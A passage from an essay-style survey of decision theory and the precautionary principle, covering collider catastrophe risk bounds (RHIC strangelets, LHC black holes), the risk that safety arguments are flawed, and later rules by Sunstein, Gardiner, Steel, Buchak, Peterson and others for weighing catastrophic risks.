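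Let q be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. By one estimate, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶q strangelets. If one strangelet is enough to destroy a star, a galaxy with 25 billion stars would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶q stars a year, averaged over ten billion years. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed a new kind that was half as common. So q must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the total risk over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is at most 2 in 100 million.

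The table gives the main published bounds for ten years of operation. The last column multiplies each by a world population of six billion.

| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron nuclei can make strangelets at energies below RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: only nuclei as heavy as gold can, but lower energies are enough | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
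| Moon: iron can, but only at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: only nuclei as heavy as gold can, and only at RHIC's energies | No useful bound | None available |
| Stars: a strangelet destroys the Earth quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars: it takes up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously and thought the more pessimistic assumptions bizarre. They also showed that the stellar bound fails if a strangelet lasts slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second. Such a strangelet would decay in space long before a star formed, but at RHIC it might have time to reach solid matter and start growing. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes but accepted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments. The committee complained that no limit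 is possible if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Manson's catastrophe principle has the same weakness, since it lets anyone replace a refuted possibility with a stranger one.

### A small chance times six billion people

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the annual risk equalled their bound of 2 in a billion, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake when it described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee withdrew the phrase, declined to say what risk was acceptable and based its argument for safety on theory. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised review.

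A 2 in 100 million chance that the collider would destroy the world amounts to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. For each person, the risk is about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad, because sensible policy is averse to risk. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

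The multiplication is correct, but 120 is an upper limit on the expected number of deaths from RHIC, not a best estimate. It comes from a bound, which is the largest risk that the evidence leaves open, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. He proposed asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk equalled the bound. This test judges the experiment by the lowest expected value that the evidence allows. Someone using a best estimate a thousand times smaller than the bound would expect 0.12 deaths. Kent's figure therefore shows that the stellar bound could not establish RHIC's safety by itself, although the physicists who derived it had claimed that it could.

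For comparison, he looked at British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, far below any of the strangelet bounds. Including the 10¹⁷ people who might live before the Earth becomes uninhabitable lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories suggested a more lenient standard, which would accept an artificial risk if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. Expected-value reasoning supports him, because the asteroid risk is the same whether or not the collider runs and so cancels out of the comparison.

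### Posner's calculation

These limits take little account of the collider's benefits. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who wrote widely on law and economics, tried to include them in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Parson (2007) reviews the calculation in *The Big One*. Posner put the benefits at $250 million a year over ten years and the total cost at $1.7 billion. Discounting future sums at 3% a year, he calculated a net benefit of about $400 million.

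He then valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion. He counted each life at $50,000 and doubled the six billion deaths to allow for future people. At a risk of one in ten million a year, the expected loss over ten years was about $500 million, which turned the gain into a net loss of $100 million.

The result depends heavily on figures that Posner had little basis for choosing. He chose a probability between the two teams' bounds, so it was not an estimate of the actual risk. He normally valued a life at $2 million or more, but reduced that figure sharply for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such risks. Parson finds the reduction unpersuasive. The reduction brings into the calculation the same neglect of small risks that Sunstein wanted governments to correct.

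| Assumptions | Approximate net value of the collider |
|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | +$400 million |
| Posner's figures | −$100 million |
| Risk of 1 in 500 million a year, from the stellar bound | +$390 million |
| Posner's risk, with each life worth $2 million | −$20 billion |
| Risk of 1 in 500 million a year, with each life worth $2 million | About zero |

Parson concludes that the calculations help to frame the questions but not to answer them. He thinks the choice depends more on what kind of society people want and how much they value exploration compared with restraint. The calculation does make the disagreement over the collider's benefit easier to see. Posner suspected that the benefit might be near zero, and even with a benefit of $200 million a year, a perfectly safe collider would barely have covered its costs.

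### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

All these calculations take a physicist's probability at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is a mistake when the probability is very small. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The total risk is then

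P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw contributes a risk of one in a million, and the case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw.

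In the running example, this correction makes no practical difference, because permission is worth about 10 at a risk of one in a billion and 9.999 at one in a million. The correction does change the decision in a less extreme case. If engineers calculate a risk of 0.01%, permission appears to be worth 9.9. But if there is a 5% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1.01%. Permission is then worth about −0.2, so the ban is better.

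A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish mistakes in calculation, in the model of a particular situation and in the underlying theory. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American weapons scientists expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The stellar argument about RHIC needed around 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

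The cosmic-ray argument had a gap. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Even in a universe where such disasters were common, all observers would be on planets that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

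Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is already almost zero, a flaw can hardly mean that the true risk is lower. They also consider that their own argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report should be taken at face value, the total risk in their example would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

The weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A mistake in a proof of safety is not itself evidence of danger, just as an error in a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless would give no reason to fear dropping one. The estimate should therefore reflect everything else known about the danger, including other arguments for safety. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction left the estimated risk extremely low. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string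 theory later undermined Wilczek's theoretical reason for dismissing black holes. Physicists then found other reasons to think colliders safe. These cases suggest that the conclusion of a flawed safety argument is often still correct, but they are far too few to show that this is so 999 times in 1,000.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Those revised theories about black holes mattered most for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built near Geneva to collide protons at record energies. Physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and two physicists had proposed using colliders to test it, so critics asked why anyone should rely on it for safety.

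Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. They first argued that several theories predict that microscopic black holes would decay rapidly. If the black holes were stable, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, so the planet's survival would be evidence that they were not dangerous. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or they would also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop those made by cosmic rays. Astronomers see many such stars that are far too old for this to be happening.

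The review concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano told a conference the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, though physicists had published no such estimate. Under the flawed-argument formula, the total risk could be that small only if the chance that the safety argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no chain of human reasoning is that reliable.

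Ord and colleagues praised the layered approach but thought it insufficient. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

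The layered arguments seem stronger than this criticism implies. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The total risk would then be below their limit if the chance of disaster after all three had failed was under about 15%. But the arguments are not fully independent, because the astronomical evidence also relies on theory to predict how black holes would behave inside stars. Kent had made the same point about strangelets. One unsuspected error could therefore weaken several layers at once, and nobody has a good way to measure how likely that is.

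### Expected value at very small probabilities

A follower of maximin would treat a 1-in-100,000 chance of destroying the Earth and a 2-in-10³⁶ chance alike. Expected-value reasoning can take the difference into account, and it also showed that the physicists were wrong to treat a small bound on the risk as if it were zero. The probabilities it requires are rough, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested estimates.

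But the larger the stakes, the harder it is for any evidence to meet the threshold. To meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year with a one-in-1,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the yearly risk if it is flawed would have to be below one in a trillion. If scientists can never show that, an expected-value reasoner who ignores the benefits will ban the experiment, just as a follower of maximin would. Benefits can be equally speculative. Kent concedes that basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves enormous numbers of future lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

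The same reasoning might also seem to rule out ordinary activities. Häggström thinks that even crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. On some estimates of how many people could ever live, a risk that small still amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone can justify any demand by claiming that enough is at stake. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster, and the expected losses cancel. This reply works for pencils and probably for streets, but not for a collider, because physicists could describe a mechanism by which running it would cause a disaster and none by which leaving it switched off would cause a comparable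 one.

Postponing the experiment can make the exact probability less important. Kent thought more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk a great deal. He wanted the public, advised by experts with no stake in the experiment, to decide what risk was acceptable well before the experiment was ready. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team estimate the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that each then criticise the other's work. A collider can wait for such research without losing much, and Giddings and Mangano published their analysis more than a year before the LHC's first collisions.

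## 2005 to 2025: precautionary rules written for catastrophes

Few technologies get the scrutiny that physicists gave the colliders, so regulators also need rules they can apply with much less evidence. From about 2005, both critics and defenders of precaution tried to write such rules. They stopped trying to cover every possible harm and limited the rules to catastrophes.

### Three reasons for extra caution

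Sunstein (2006), the precautionary principle's best-known critic, proposed one of these rules in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst case. Two of his three reasons amount to complaints that people fail to follow expected value.

The first complaint is that people sometimes don't appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing 200 million people amounts to 200,000 expected deaths, but it may trouble the public less than an accident certain to kill 500. The second is that politicians put off precautions when voters would bear the burden now and the benefits would come much later. Election dates wouldn't matter to someone adding up the consequences for everyone. But a minister who bans the technology in the running example gives up a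 likely gain during her own term, while the catastrophe might not come until she has left office.

A legislature might sensibly adopt a fixed rule to guard against both mistakes, but it could also correct for them twice. Suppose analysts have correctly put the probability of catastrophe at 0.6%, so that permission is worth 3.94. If officials then halve the threshold for a ban to offset public complacency, which did not affect the analysts' estimate, they ban the technology and lose an expected 2.94.

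Only Sunstein's remaining reason departs from expected-value reasoning. It is the exception he had already made, that regulators who can't assign probabilities may reasonably follow maximin.

A companion article, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), adds a rule for irreversible harms. When regulators don't know how large or how likely such a harm is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This is Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, and it is fully compatible with expected value. Sunstein applies the two rules to subjects including global warming, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism.

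### Being shot or slapped

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also started from cases where the probabilities are unknown, but he wanted to defend the precautionary principle, not replace it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he asks the reader to choose between two gambles without knowing the odds. The first ends with you either receiving $100 or being shot, and the second with you either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. A follower of maximin would choose the second, and so would nearly everyone else.

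Knowing the odds could change the answer. Sunstein points out that the first option might be better if it almost always paid the $100 and the second almost always led to the slap. In his example, the chance of being shot is one in ten million, lower than the one-in-four-million risk of dying on a car trip. But Gardiner's chooser doesn't know the odds, and an extra $50 means little to her compared with being shot.

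Rawls set three conditions for using maximin: the odds are unknown, the decision-maker has little interest in further gains, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner applies these conditions to public policy and adds a fourth, that the outcomes must be in some sense realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thought climate change could plausibly meet all of these conditions. The climate system is too complex for anyone to assign reliable probabilities to the size, distribution and timing of the damage, which might be catastrophic. The cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was said to be manageable for the world economy, especially compared with the damage. He thought there was also a reasonable case that genetically modified crops meet the conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the public controversy over climate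 precautions is about whether the conditions hold, not what the rule means.

The claim about cost is the weakest part of the climate argument. A family that can afford its mortgage payments may still care a great deal about the money. Gardiner also compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cuts might prevent, and the result depends on how likely that damage is.

### Caring little for the gains

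Sunstein objects that the rule is trivial, because nobody needs a special principle to see that a society should remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if it can do so while giving up almost nothing. Steel makes the objection more precise in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that even rules that often conflict with maximin recommend the same choice.

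The running example supports Steel's argument. Suppose success is worth only 1.1, compared with 1 for a ban, so that the condition about gains is met. Minimax regret then favours the ban, because the greatest regret is 0.1 for a ban and 1,001 for permission. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely also favours the ban, and expected-value reasoning does too unless the probability of catastrophe is below about one in 10,000. Steel concludes that such a case gives little guidance about which rule to follow once the gains matter.

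Gardiner's everyday example, insurance, has the same weakness. A homeowner who has no idea how likely a fire is will pay a modest premium to avoid ruin. A homeowner who knows the odds and maximises expected utility will also pay it, because money would matter far more to her after a fire than it does now.

The philosopher Jon Elster had earlier defended maximin for decisions about nuclear power, provided the options' best outcomes were equally good. In the running example, that condition would make success worth 1, the same as a ban. Permission could then never turn out better than the ban and might turn out much worse, so the ban would be the better choice even without maximin.

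Sunstein thinks real disputes are seldom like this. Countries that applied maximin to the climate would have to spend enormous sums immediately, and the resulting rise in energy prices would probably cause unemployment and poverty. Removing the worst case in every possible pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely. He has also said that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now seem badly outdated as examples of where to use maximin.

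The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another defense of the condition, in which Jonathan Aldred interprets "caring little for the gains" to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. A government could then value cheap food highly and still refuse to risk extinction for it. This reading keeps the rule from being trivial but makes it much more demanding. If success in the running example were worth a million, the government would still have to give it up to avoid any realistic chance of the catastrophe, and the argument would depend entirely on which chances count as realistic.

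Gardiner also hoped his principle captured a core that other precautionary ideas could build on. *There is no core to precaution* disputes this using the precautions people take in navigation, which are too varied to rank from weak to strong. It concludes that no single decision rule could capture them. That is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of "precaution", but a government could still adopt one rule for one kind of danger.

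### Which threats are realistic?

Hopster (2021) observes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that nearly everyone who defends precaution accepts some version of Gardiner's demand for credible threats. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this demand the "anti-paranoia requirement". The requirement is hard to apply because defenders often want to use the precautionary principle in cases without reliable probabilities. An official must then decide whether a threat is too likely to ignore without being able to say how likely it is.

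She could ask for a scientific explanation of how the harm might happen. The philosopher David Resnik proposes something like this, using standards such as coherence with other knowledge and similarity to past cases. But he accepts that a threat can be plausible by these standards even if people think it almost impossible. A strangelet disaster might well have counted as plausible, since physicists could describe it step by step even though they thought each step unlikely.

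Even when scientists offer a probability, the official has to decide how far to trust it. Hopster imagines a climate projection that gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050. The model behind the figure may be inadequate, and nobody knows what future emissions will be. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson have argued that defenders of precaution have no clear way to combine the 18% with doubts about its source. An expected-value reasoner could use the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed safety arguments, but she would have to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and what the risk would be if it were. Many advocates of precaution distrust estimates of that kind.

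Many of these advocates also hold that the worse a catastrophe would be, the less evidence a regulator needs before acting. Hopster agrees, but only if the threat first meets a minimum standard of evidence, however bad it is. He thinks the health scare over 5G telephone networks fails that standard, so the size of the imagined harm makes no difference. If there are good scientific grounds to fear that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would cause a catastrophe, even limited evidence should be enough to hold that technology back.

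Requiring less evidence as the harm grows is close to expected-value reasoning, where a larger harm can also make up for a lower probability. But the fixed minimum, unlike anything in expected-value reasoning, can make a precautionary rule the less cautious of the two. Suppose the catastrophe in the running example has a value of minus 1,000,000 and a probability of one in 50,000. Permitting the technology then has an expected value of about minus 10, so an expected-value reasoner bans it, but a regulator who ignores every threat less likely than one in 10,000 permits it.

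### Which option is the cautious one?

People who agree on the threats may still disagree about which option is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, others think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way. If the lake's death is valued at minus 12 and the harm to animals at minus 5, the outcomes are as follows.

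| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the authorities do nothing, because adding the chemical could leave them with both a dead lake and harmed animals. Under minimax regret, they add it, because their maximum regret would be 5, compared with 7 if they did nothing. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to benefits a society forgoes. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he considers doing nothing the cautious choice.

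This result is odd for a rule meant to protect the environment, since the authorities let the lake die if the first group of scientists is right. With probabilities, they could treat the lake if the chance that treatment would save it is more than 5 in 12 (about 42%). At that probability, the gain of 7 from saving the lake and the loss of 5 from treating it uselessly are equal once each is weighted by its chance of happening.

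In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) concludes that anyone who uses maximin must apply it equally to every option, including the supposed remedy. The outcomes must also be comparable, or nobody can tell which is worst. That is a problem if, for example, the worst case under one option is the loss of a species and under another the loss of a people's way of life. He agrees that far-fetched scenarios must be left out and that the line is hard to draw in a principled way.

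He also warns that many locally cautious decisions may add up to an incautious policy. In a medical example Steel discusses, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation protects her patient from infection. But if every surgeon does so for every patient, resistant bacteria may spread until the drugs no longer work for anyone.

### Holding the remedy to the same standard

The antibiotics example comes from the philosopher Per Sandin, who used it to answer Sunstein's paralysis argument. Sandin suggested that infection is the relevant danger in a surgical ward, so antibiotics count as the precaution and resistance doesn't count against them. Steel rejects this answer because it gives doctors no reason to ignore a serious and plausible harm. The answer also seems to confirm Sunstein's suspicion that precaution looks coherent only to people who consider one danger at a time.

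Others have appealed to the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that governments act when they regulate, so the idea, if it has any force here, counts against a ban that would harm people. He also thinks a minimum standard of evidence is not enough, because the dangers of the remedy may meet it too.

His own answer starts from *proportionality*, the requirement that precautions match the threat. In Hopster's summary, he divides this into *consistency*, which means that a precaution must not be worse than the threat it addresses, and *efficiency*, which means keeping the precaution's harmful side effects as small as possible.

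Consistency deals with the simpler cases of paralysis, such as the ban that might raise food prices. The regulator can limit the rule to harms more serious than higher food prices, and then ban the technology without contradicting herself. If strict containment would remove the danger just as well and affect food prices less, efficiency favours containment.

Steel also requires that scientific uncertainty not paralyse a government facing a serious threat. A regulator whose standard rules out every option must therefore change it. When both options might end in catastrophe, she could ask for stronger evidence until only one of the dangers still qualified. This is a workable answer to the claim that precaution forbids everything, but it lets her choose the standard after seeing which option it would rule out. And if the evidence for both catastrophes is equally strong, no change in the standard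 will separate them.

Asking for stronger evidence also amounts to roughly comparing how likely the dangers are. Steel's rule is therefore closer to expected-value reasoning than maximin is, although his regulator doesn't multiply probabilities by the value of outcomes and may use the rule even when some probabilities are known.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* lies between expected value and maximin. It lets people give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak offers it as an alternative to the precautionary principle that still takes into account what precautions cost.

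When there are several possible outcomes, a person ranks them from worst to best. To the value of the worst she adds each improvement over the outcome before it, multiplied by the function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's example is a job at a new company. There is a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The chances of getting at least 4, 6 and 7 are therefore 80%, 30% and 1%. With ordinary probabilities, the job is worth

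1 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.01 = 4.01,

which is its expected utility. A cautious person might square each probability, so that r(p) = p². For her, the job is worth

1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.0001 ≈ 3.10.

The better outcomes count for less, but each of them still counts for something.

In the running example, the threshold for a ban with the square function comes from setting the value of permission equal to that of the ban:

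−1,000 + 1,010(1 − p)² = 1

(1 − p)² = 1,001 / 1,010 ≈ 0.99109

1 − p ≈ 0.99553

p ≈ 0.0045.

This is about half the expected-value threshold of 0.89%, because squaring 1 − p has nearly the same effect as doubling p, the probability of catastrophe. When p is small, (1 − p)² is almost exactly 1 − 2p.

A more cautious person could use a higher power, but raising the power soon has strange consequences for ordinary choices. The last column of this table shows the smallest certain gain each person would accept instead of an even chance of 1,000 or nothing.

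| Function r(p) | Threshold for a ban | Certain gain she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 0.89% | 500 |
| p² | 0.45% | 250 |
| p¹⁰ | 0.09% | About 1 |
| p¹⁰⁰ | 0.009% | Practically nothing |

Hardly anyone would call the last two attitudes reasonable. Reasonable caution, at least of the simple kind in the table, doesn't move the threshold very far, though other functions could give extra weight to small risks while treating 50-50 chances more normally. Someone who wants to ban the technology when the chance of catastrophe is one in a million has to assume a worse catastrophe or a smaller benefit, or argue for the ban in a different way.

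Buchak thinks that reasonable people can differ widely about risk, and that evidence won't bring them to agree. In her example, someone chooses between music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1. Failure at either is worth nothing. Music school has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.99. With the square function, which squares the probability of success, music school is worth 0.1 and law school about 0.98. Buchak considers both choices reasonable, although it would be unreasonable to choose law if success in music were 98% likely.

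These differences matter most for choices made only once. Someone who squares her probabilities would take a certain $4 over a coin toss for $10, which she values at $2.50. But she would choose a long series of such tosses over $4 for each one, because the average payoff is almost certain to be close to $5.

A government also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Future generations will bear the consequences of climate change, and nobody can ask them how they feel about risk. She concludes that present governments should accept heavy costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

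A simple case shows how this can change the choice of policy. Suppose drastic climate change is worth 0 under any policy. If it doesn't happen, unrestricted industry is worth 10 and strict limits are worth 8. The risk of drastic change is 20% with unrestricted industry and 5% with strict limits. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value, 8 compared with 7.6. The square function reverses the ranking, with strict limits worth 7.22 and unrestricted industry worth 6.4.

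Buchak's assumption about other people's caution is easier to accept for a danger that one generation imposes on another than for a technology whose users would share its risks and benefits. If nearly all the users would accept the risk, it seems wrong to refuse it because the most cautious reasonable person would refuse it. Buchak also assumes that the interests of people living up to about 200 years from now count as much, or nearly as much, as those of people alive today, which she admits is controversial.

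Buchak's theory also differs from Sunstein's and Gardiner's on what should happen when the science improves. Their case for maximin depends on not knowing the probabilities, so it no longer applies once scientists have good estimates. If research showed that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 0.6%, Sunstein's argument from uncertainty would no longer support a ban, but a person who squared her probabilities would still want one. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that caution about bad outcomes is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown odds. This seems right for people who mainly worry about how bad the catastrophe would be, since better estimates wouldn't make it less bad.

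### Can a precautionary rule allow any trade-offs?

Martin Peterson tried to show in 2006 that no version of the precautionary principle can work as a decision rule. He stated minimal conditions that he thought every advocate of the principle would accept and proved that they conflict with other widely accepted conditions on rational choice.

His first result concerns a strict version, under which a decision-maker should prefer whichever act is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and should be indifferent between acts for which a fatal outcome is equally likely. But nobody should be indifferent between two technologies that each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe if one has a 90% chance of success and the other has a 10% chance. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, accepts that an advocate of precaution might drop the requirement of indifference and choose between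 equally dangerous acts on other grounds.

The second result is more serious because it uses a much weaker version of the principle. An act that is more likely to lead to a fatal outcome is ruled out only if the outcomes are equally bad, the risks are not negligible, and the difference between them is large enough to matter. Peterson combined this with three other conditions:

- The decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.
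- She never prefers an act if another does at least as well whatever happens.
- Some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for a worse balance of ordinary outcomes.

Peterson called the last of these the Archimedean condition, and he proved that nobody can satisfy all four requirements at once.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts the proof but disputes its premises. Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but many advocates of precaution want it most when people cannot, as with the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also observes that Peterson's formula compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. An act with a single 5% risk of catastrophe would rank below one with six separate 2% risks, even though those risks total 12%.

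Boyer-Kassem's main target is the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. People who think that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe will reject it at once. Steel had objected that nobody could say, without being arbitrary, what change in the risk of catastrophe would exactly balance a change in ordinary outcomes. Peterson suggested he could extend his theorem to values that people can't compare, but Boyer-Kassem doubted it and stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

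Stewart has since shown that the conflict remains under far weaker assumptions. He assumes only that any set of options includes at least one acceptable option. People don't have to be able to rank all their options, or always say which of two events is more likely. This allows for values that nobody can compare. Suppose three policies can legitimately be ranked in two ways, either A, B, C or C, B, A. Neither A nor B is better under both rankings, but A and C are acceptable because each comes first in one of them. B is not acceptable because it comes first in neither.

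Stewart also replaces exact balancing with a much weaker condition. It requires only one pair of options in which the more dangerous one is acceptable even though its extra risk of catastrophe is large enough to matter. The two options must have the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic and none of which has a negligible probability.

Suppose two plans in the running example can each lead to success worth 10, a modest result worth 1, or the catastrophe. The safer plan has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance of success, which gives it an expected value of about 0.9. The riskier plan has a 0.3% risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance of success, which gives it an expected value of about 6.1. If 0.1% is not negligible and tripling it is a large enough increase to matter, Peterson's weak principle rules out the riskier plan, so anyone who finds that plan acceptable must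 reject the principle.

The contradiction is unsurprising, because one condition forbids every trade-off of a certain kind and the other allows at least one. The proof is useful because it shows that the contradiction depends on allowing at least one such trade-off. Steel's complaint about exact balancing no longer matters, and the proof does not need to assume that people can compare all values. An advocate can still consistently avoid the contradiction by denying that any such trade-off is acceptable, but she then has to reject every riskier plan of this kind, however great its ordinary benefits.

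She might try to allow trade-offs by ignoring small differences in risk. Stefánsson proves that, given some further weak conditions, this makes her preferences circular. Suppose a government ignores any increase in risk below 0.1 percentage points. It could accept ten improvements to a technology one after another, each adding 0.05 points of risk and some benefit. But the final version is 0.5 points riskier than the original, so the government prefers the original, even though it preferred each new version to the one before it.

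A decision-maker might instead ignore any catastrophic risk below some fixed level. Stefánsson shows that officials then can't safely judge policies one at a time. If the level is 0.1%, ten independent policies that each carry a 0.05% risk would all pass, although together they carry a risk of about 0.5%. To avoid this, officials would have to assess all the policies they will ever consider together, which is impossible. This is a more exact form of Hansson's warning about local caution.

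These results don't apply when nobody can say even roughly which option is more dangerous. Stefánsson thinks such complete ignorance hardly ever occurs. Steel, as he told Stefánsson, reads the results as a list of the standard principles a defender of precaution has to reject.

### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart suggests that the trouble may come from using precaution and trade-offs at the same time, and considers using them in sequence. He starts from a rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi for people who have a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single one. They keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of those probabilities. If more than one option remains, they can use a further rule to choose between them, which could be a cautious one.

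In the running example, a government that considers the worst case only as a second step reaches the same decisions as one that compares each option's lowest expected value. Both ban the technology if the reasonable probabilities of catastrophe run from 0.1% to 5%, and permit it if they run only from 0.1% to 0.5%. Permission is best at every probability in the narrower range, so the first government discards the ban before considering the worst case.

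## 2009 to 2022: extreme climate outcomes, ruin and risks taken again and again

Levi's rule, like most of the others so far, works only if each option has a finite expected value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that climate policies may not have one. Gardiner had treated the climate's unknown probabilities as a reason to set expected value aside, but Weitzman kept it and tried to show that it leads to extreme caution on its own. He called his result the *dismal theorem*.

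### How an expected loss becomes infinite

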